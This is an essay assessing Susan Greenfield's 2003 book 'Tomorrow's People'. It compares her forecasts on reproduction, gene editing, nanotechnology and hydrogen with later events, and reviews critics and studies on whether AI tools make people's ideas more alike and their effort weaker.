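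Embryo screening is the furthest along. Clinics have tested IVF embryos for serious single-gene diseases since 1990, so parents who carry one can avoid passing it on. A few American companies now sell scores that combine thousands of small genetic effects to estimate an embryo's risk of common diseases and sometimes its height or intelligence. The publisher's blurb for *Tomorrow's People* describes a world in which "even our characters are genetically shaped before birth". These scores are a very weak version of that. Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would gain about 2.5 IQ points over the average of the ten. Patients can choose only among the embryos they have, and most have fewer than ten.

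Whether anyone can become a parent at any age depends on what counts as parenthood. With donated eggs, a few women have given birth in their seventies, and same-sex couples have children with the help of donors and surrogates. Enabling any couple to have a child with genes from both partners would require making eggs or sperm from other cells. In 2023 Japanese researchers reported doing this in mice, producing pups with two fathers. In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University put the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs and induced the eggs to shed about half the skin-cell chromosomes. Roughly 9% of the resulting eggs developed for about six days after fertilisation, and all of those embryos had abnormal chromosomes. The team thought clinical use was at least a decade away.

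If that work succeeds, more unusual families become possible. BBC Science Focus' *The end of sex?* describes two that are still only ideas. A "unibaby" would have a single genetic parent. In "multiplex parenting", laboratories would make eggs and sperm from embryos so that four or more people could contribute equally to one child.

Gene editing has reached patients, but mostly not in the form Greenfield had in mind. Doctors can now edit the cells of people who are ill, and in 2025 a team in Philadelphia described treating a baby with an editing therapy designed for his own rare mutation. Patients do not pass these changes on, whereas editing an embryo alters every cell of the future child, whose descendants may inherit the change. He Jiankui edited embryos in China and announced the birth of twin girls in 2018. BBC Science Focus notes that the scientist worked in secret, and a Chinese court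 later sent him to prison.

The "24th chromosome" would avoid one risk of editing, because the chosen genes would sit on a separate chromosome and not disturb the existing ones. Anderson called it a favourite fantasy. The idea had some basis in 2003, since researchers had built the first human artificial chromosomes in cultured cells in 1997. Their methods have since improved, but an extra chromosome that works in cultured cells is still far from one that is safe in a child. Cells can lose it as they divide, and a person with a single copy would pass it to only about half of their children unless scientists found a way round that.

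The forecast of artificial wombs can look closer to coming true than it is. Asimov Press' *To Be Born in a Bag* reports that researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia kept fetal lambs growing outside the womb for up to four weeks. Their device supplied oxygen and removed carbon dioxide, as a placenta does, and the US Food and Drug Administration later began to consider human trials. But the lambs had already done much of their growing inside a ewe, and the human patients would be extremely premature babies.

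Doctors have a medical reason to improve artificial wombs for late pregnancy, because premature babies need them, but early pregnancy presents no comparable need. Asterisk's *Artificial Wombs When* explains why small advances at the early stage would not help patients. An IVF embryo grows in a laboratory for a few days and then has to go into a uterus. If the laboratory keeps it longer, it can no longer implant. A laboratory would therefore have to manage the entire pregnancy before it had anything to offer.

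### Facts on tap

In a 2006 speech to the House of Lords, Greenfield imagined a computer in a watch that could supply the date of the Battle of Hastings on request. Watches can now do this. She thought that memory might then matter less and that asking good questions would matter more. Anderson found "good sense" in the book's chapter on education, which argues that people who can instantly look up any fact still need to learn, because education is mostly about something other than having facts.

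AI is a harder test of this claim than the watch was, because a pupil can now ask it for the whole essay. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) describes a Stanford review that found 1,686 papers on the subject, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. In those 52, students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, although neither use helped consistently.

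The comparison supports Greenfield, since students gained less from a finished answer than from help in working one out. But she also claimed, more specifically, that facts become useful only to someone who already has a framework to put them in. To test this, researchers would need to give the same AI tutor to pupils who know a subject well and pupils who don't, and see whether the first group gains more. If the tutor's explanations helped beginners just as much, it would be helping them build the framework she thought they needed to have already.

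The Economist's reviewer also reported a forecast that reading and writing would become redundant. Speech recognition is now good enough to make that imaginable, but people still type many of their questions to chatbots and read the replies.

### Nanotechnology and hydrogen

Two reviewers disagreed about nanotechnology in October 2003. The Economist's reviewer said its uses seemed "almost limitless". Anderson, who had won a Nobel prize for work on the physics of solids, called it a fad that developed partly to revive a "moribund hardware science".

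Anderson has been right so far about the machines. Chemists have built molecules that turn like motors, work that won the 2016 Nobel prize in chemistry, but nobody is close to building anything like the book's appearance-changing devices. Anderson was too harsh about the rest of the field. The Covid vaccines from Pfizer and Moderna, which more than a billion people have received, use fatty particles about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across to carry genetic instructions into cells. These particles are useful because they are simple. They protect a fragile cargo, get it into a cell and fall apart, without having to steer or make decisions.

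On hydrogen, Anderson's criticism has lasted better. Greenfield took seriously President George W. Bush's plan for an economy running on hydrogen and fuel cells, and Anderson objected that it would "simply move the hot potato from one hand to the other". Making hydrogen takes energy, and producers still make nearly all of it from fossil fuels, so a hydrogen car with a clean exhaust usually means carbon dioxide emissions at the plant that made its fuel. Bush said in January 2003 that a child born then, who would now be 23, might drive a hydrogen car as their first. Worldwide, drivers bought more than 17 million electric cars in 2024, counting plug-in hybrids, and only about 13,000 hydrogen ones. Hydrogen may still be useful for making steel and fertiliser, where batteries can't replace it.

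### Why the screens came first

The forecasts that have wholly or partly come true rely mainly on software, screens and sensors, or on older medicine such as egg donation, while the rest would need a new kind of cloth, machine or body. Part of the reason is how much harm a mistake can do. A company can release a poor companion app, watch what users do and replace it within weeks. Someone who adds a chromosome to an embryo may have to wait decades to learn what it does, and the person affected cannot consent beforehand, so regulators are slower to allow it.

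So far, this order of arrival gives little support to Greenfield's claim that new technologies would affect people more deeply than old ones by directly modifying their brains and bodies. Apart from brain implants for a small number of patients, the inventions that have spread since 2003 mostly work through screens and speakers. Her broader argument, that the private ego depends on a person's surroundings, does not require implants or edited genes. If the new devices are weakening the private ego, they are probably doing so by changing people's habits and the company they keep.

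## Does technology wear away individuality? The objections and the later evidence

Of the four critics discussed here, only Anderson accepted Greenfield's warning, and he thought she had argued it badly. The Economist's reviewer, Clements and the American columnist Annalee Newitz doubted that technology would wear away the private ego. Like Greenfield, they argued mostly from general experience. Since chatbots arrived, researchers have run experiments on one part of the dispute, whether networked tools make people passive and alike.

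### Anderson: too many marvels

Anderson would happily read almost anything, but he struggled through every chapter of *Tomorrow's People*. He dismissed most of it as "technohype" that Greenfield had not stopped to evaluate. He still thought her message "important and chilling", and he believed that information technology was already weakening social ties and strengthening fundamentalism. He therefore wondered why she described the technologies "in such loving detail" and was so dismissive of the people who resist them. He suggested that writing a novel would have forced her to choose a side.

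Greenfield could answer that she describes the new life in detail so that readers feel some of its attraction, because she fears people will accept it for being pleasant. That would justify a few long examples, but hardly seven chapters of them. If Anderson's account is fair, the book gave readers in 2003 little help in seeing that conversation with computers would matter long before the 24th chromosome did.

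### The Economist: people refuse what repels them

The Economist's reviewer thought Greenfield had allowed too little for the "yuck" factor. The reviewer wrote that people are stubborn and quite good at avoiding things they don't like.

But very little in Greenfield's future is disgusting. Her people give up their independence gradually, as they accept conveniences that offer comfort and company. Disgust might put someone off an artificial womb, but it would do little to stop them from relying on a helpful phone.

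The decision by two American school districts to restrict a popular technology counts against the idea that people will drift into whatever engineers offer them. In September 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT came out, the country's two largest districts announced bans on student use of generative AI, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students.

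The districts' bans are weaker evidence for the "yuck" factor. Adults made these decisions for children, and a district seldom needs to ban something its pupils find repellent. Districts also have little control over what pupils use at home. The bans suggest that institutions can refuse a technology that individuals like, a remedy Greenfield said little about. But the adults who chose them finished school before chatbots existed. A harder test of her fear that people will lose the ability to choose will come when people who grew up with AI run the districts.

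### Clements: tools have always shaped minds

Much like Clark, Clements argued that every tool since the carved animal bone has helped shape the human mind. His example was the cochlear implant, which lets many deaf people perceive sound. He thought only "deaf separatists" would say it erodes its user's identity. He agreed that private life was shrinking, but he mainly blamed state intrusion, along with a "therapeutic ethos" that had left people with a thinner idea of themselves. He thought people were already alienated and afraid of each other, and liked text messages because these kept others at a distance.

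The long history of tools supports Greenfield's case as much as it weakens it, because if every tool shapes minds, some may shape them badly, and people have reason to ask which. A cochlear implant gives its user more to think about, whereas a program that drafts someone's opinions does part of their thinking for them. Clements's distinction between the state and technology is also hard to maintain, because governments now conduct much of their surveillance through phone records, cameras and databases.

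His argument about culture is stronger. When a society acquires new attitudes and new devices in the same years, it is hard to tell which is changing people. Experiments can partly solve this problem. If researchers give a tool to a random half of a group from one culture, culture cannot explain a difference that then appears between the halves, although it may still matter more in society at large.

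### Newitz: the danger is too much individualism

In *Fake Future*, a newspaper column of December 2004, Newitz ridiculed the claim that the internet would be the first thing to change human thought and feeling in 50,000 years. She said that people from before the first cities would probably think we already live in a virtual world. She also thought Greenfield had misunderstood what people do online. In Newitz's view, they mostly talk, play games together or publish "long, individualistic rants", and none of this is more mind-numbing than seeing the same friends at the pub every night. If the internet did cause trouble, she expected it to come from rampant individualism, with newspapers giving way to news tailored to each reader. She thought worrying about cybersex was a luxury in a world with war, hunger and epidemics.

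This described the internet of 2004 well, and tailored feeds have since become a normal way to get the news. But someone can publish constantly without thinking independently. EdTechNow's *Is Greenfield an alarmist?* (2014), a blog post that urged readers to take her seriously, complained that social networks turn young people into "purveyors of fashionable opinion". Newitz's ranters also had to write their own rants, whereas people can now ask a chatbot for one. If millions of them ask the same few models, they could publish more than ever but with less variety.

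### Do people's ideas become more alike?

Researchers call it homogenisation when different people's writing or ideas become more alike. To measure it, they usually have software turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For two texts with lists A and B, they then calculate the cosine similarity, cos θ = (A·B) / (‖A‖‖B‖), which equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and is close to 0 when the texts have little in common.

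The broadest evidence comes from *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), which combined 61 results from 19 studies comparing people who worked with AI and people who worked without it. It found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity with AI. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, puts the increase at d = 0.334, or about a third of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI-assisted result would resemble others in its group more than an unassisted one would about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

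The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker when they could list any uses they liked for a paperclip. Dolan (2026) describes a likely cause in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same verbal creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. A single chatbot did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but the chatbots' answers resembled one another far more than the people's did. Asking a different company's model may therefore add less variety than expected.

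The change also appears outside the laboratory, in college applications. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) describes a study by Moon and colleagues of admissions essays from before and after ChatGPT's release. The applicants' vocabulary became more varied, but their ideas and themes became less so, which a reader who judged individuality by style could easily have missed.

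Whether AI wears away individuality depends largely on who has the idea. In a preregistered experiment on metaphors, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), the range of metaphors narrowed when AI supplied the ideas but persisted when people supplied them and AI only polished the wording. This fits Greenfield's theory fairly well, since she cares more about private thought than about prose. It also suggests that people can protect their individuality fairly easily by coming up with their own ideas.

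A lasting change in the self would have to persist after the tool is gone. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) followed 61 students, 31 of whom used ChatGPT for creative tasks on five consecutive days. Everyone worked unaided on the days before and after, and again a month later. The ChatGPT users did better while they had it, but most of their advantage then disappeared. Their ideas, however, remained more alike than the control group's. Average similarity began at 0.36 in the control group and 0.35 in the ChatGPT group, and after a month it was 0.33 and 0.39 respectively.

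This is the closest anyone has come to showing the effect Greenfield predicted, but the study was small and the last test was a single task, thinking of uses for a sponge. Comparing 31 people with one another gives 465 pairs, and a difference looks more certain than it is if researchers treat those pairs as independent. De Rooij and Biskjaer found other signs that the effect persists, though they call this evidence preliminary because few studies have looked for it. All these studies measure how much people differ from one another, not whether they still feel like separate people.

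### Does the help make people passive?

Other researchers have studied cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task, such as remembering or drafting, to a tool. In the best-known experiment, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology divided 54 people into three groups of 18. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT, one with a search engine and one with no tool, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. Each person did this three times. Eighteen of them returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote unaided and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT.

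The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is coordinated. They also had more trouble quoting essays they had finished minutes earlier, and felt less ownership of them. Kosmyna and colleagues noted that by the third session many were mostly copying and pasting. When former ChatGPT users had to write alone, their connectivity was below the level unaided writers had reached with practice, and they reused phrases from their ChatGPT sessions. Even so, human teachers gave those essays relatively high marks.

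Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on* *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculated that a study of this design needed about 159 participants. They also found that the original paper is inconsistent about the direction of one result from the fourth session. People in that session wrote on topics they had already covered, so familiarity could explain some of the changes. Weaker connectivity might reflect a different strategy or lower motivation. The search-engine group also relied on a tool, yet they quoted their essays as well as the unaided writers did.

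The critics' point about ownership is the most directly relevant to the private ego. People who pasted in much of an essay and then said it was not fully theirs were probably right, which suggests that they could still tell their own thoughts from a machine's. It would be more worrying if they had copied the essay and believed they had thought of it all themselves.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on effort. It reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people in total. Some participants could use GPT-5 while they worked. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

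| Trial | People analysed | Solved unaided: AI group / control | Skipped: AI group / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% (not significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first trial probably overestimated the harm. The researchers excluded people who could not solve at least three of the practice problems, but weak participants with GPT-5 could pass by copying its answers, so more of them stayed in the AI group than in the group without it. In the second trial, everyone took a short test before the AI was available, and the gap was six percentage points, down from 17 in the first.

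How people used the AI also seemed to matter. In the second trial, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The participants chose how to use the AI, so the hint-seekers may have been more motivated, although the groups had done about equally well beforehand. The Stanford review of AI in education also suggests that how people use AI matters.

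These trials show that about ten minutes of easy answers can make people do worse and, in two of the three trials, give up more often. They do not show that the people themselves changed, because the researchers tested everyone immediately and nobody knows how long the effect lasted. Pay also did not depend on correct answers, so someone who had just lost a convenient helper had little reason to keep trying.

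Evidence over longer periods is harder to interpret. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million exchanges with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem it could do for them, and they later remembered less in supervised tests. Because the analysis did not assign students to use ChatGPT, it cannot establish that ChatGPT caused this lasting loss of learning. Forgetting a lesson is also much less serious than the loss of individuality Greenfield feared.

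To test her claim properly, researchers would have to follow people for years and measure more than their output. They might ask whether regular AI users can defend an unpopular opinion, enjoy an afternoon alone, or tell which of their views they worked out for themselves. They could also compare pupils under the school bans in New York and Los Angeles with similar pupils elsewhere, provided they recorded how much AI each child used at home.

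### How Greenfield carried the argument on

In a 2006 speech to the House of Lords, Greenfield extended her worry about sameness to human enhancement. She said that improving everybody equally would produce a "monotonously homogenous world", though she thought it more likely that only a minority would benefit. In *ID* (2008) she moved a little towards Newitz, treating excessive self-absorption as a danger alongside the loss of self in sensation, and hoping for a balance. In 2013 she published a novel, as Anderson had advised. *2121* is about a conflict between screen-absorbed hedonists and austere "Neo-Puritans". It needed a plot and characters, which she had been unable to write in her earlier attempt at fiction, and reviewers mostly disliked it. *Mind Change* (2014) returned to non-fiction and relied more on published research about social networks, games and search engines. In 2015 the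 psychologists Vaughan Bell, Dorothy Bishop and Andrew Przybylski objected in the medical journal BMJ that her public claims about digital technology did not rest on a fair appraisal of the evidence. She nevertheless kept to her original premise, and in *Children and Young People*, a 2019 speech to the Lords, she still described human brains as "highly personalised".
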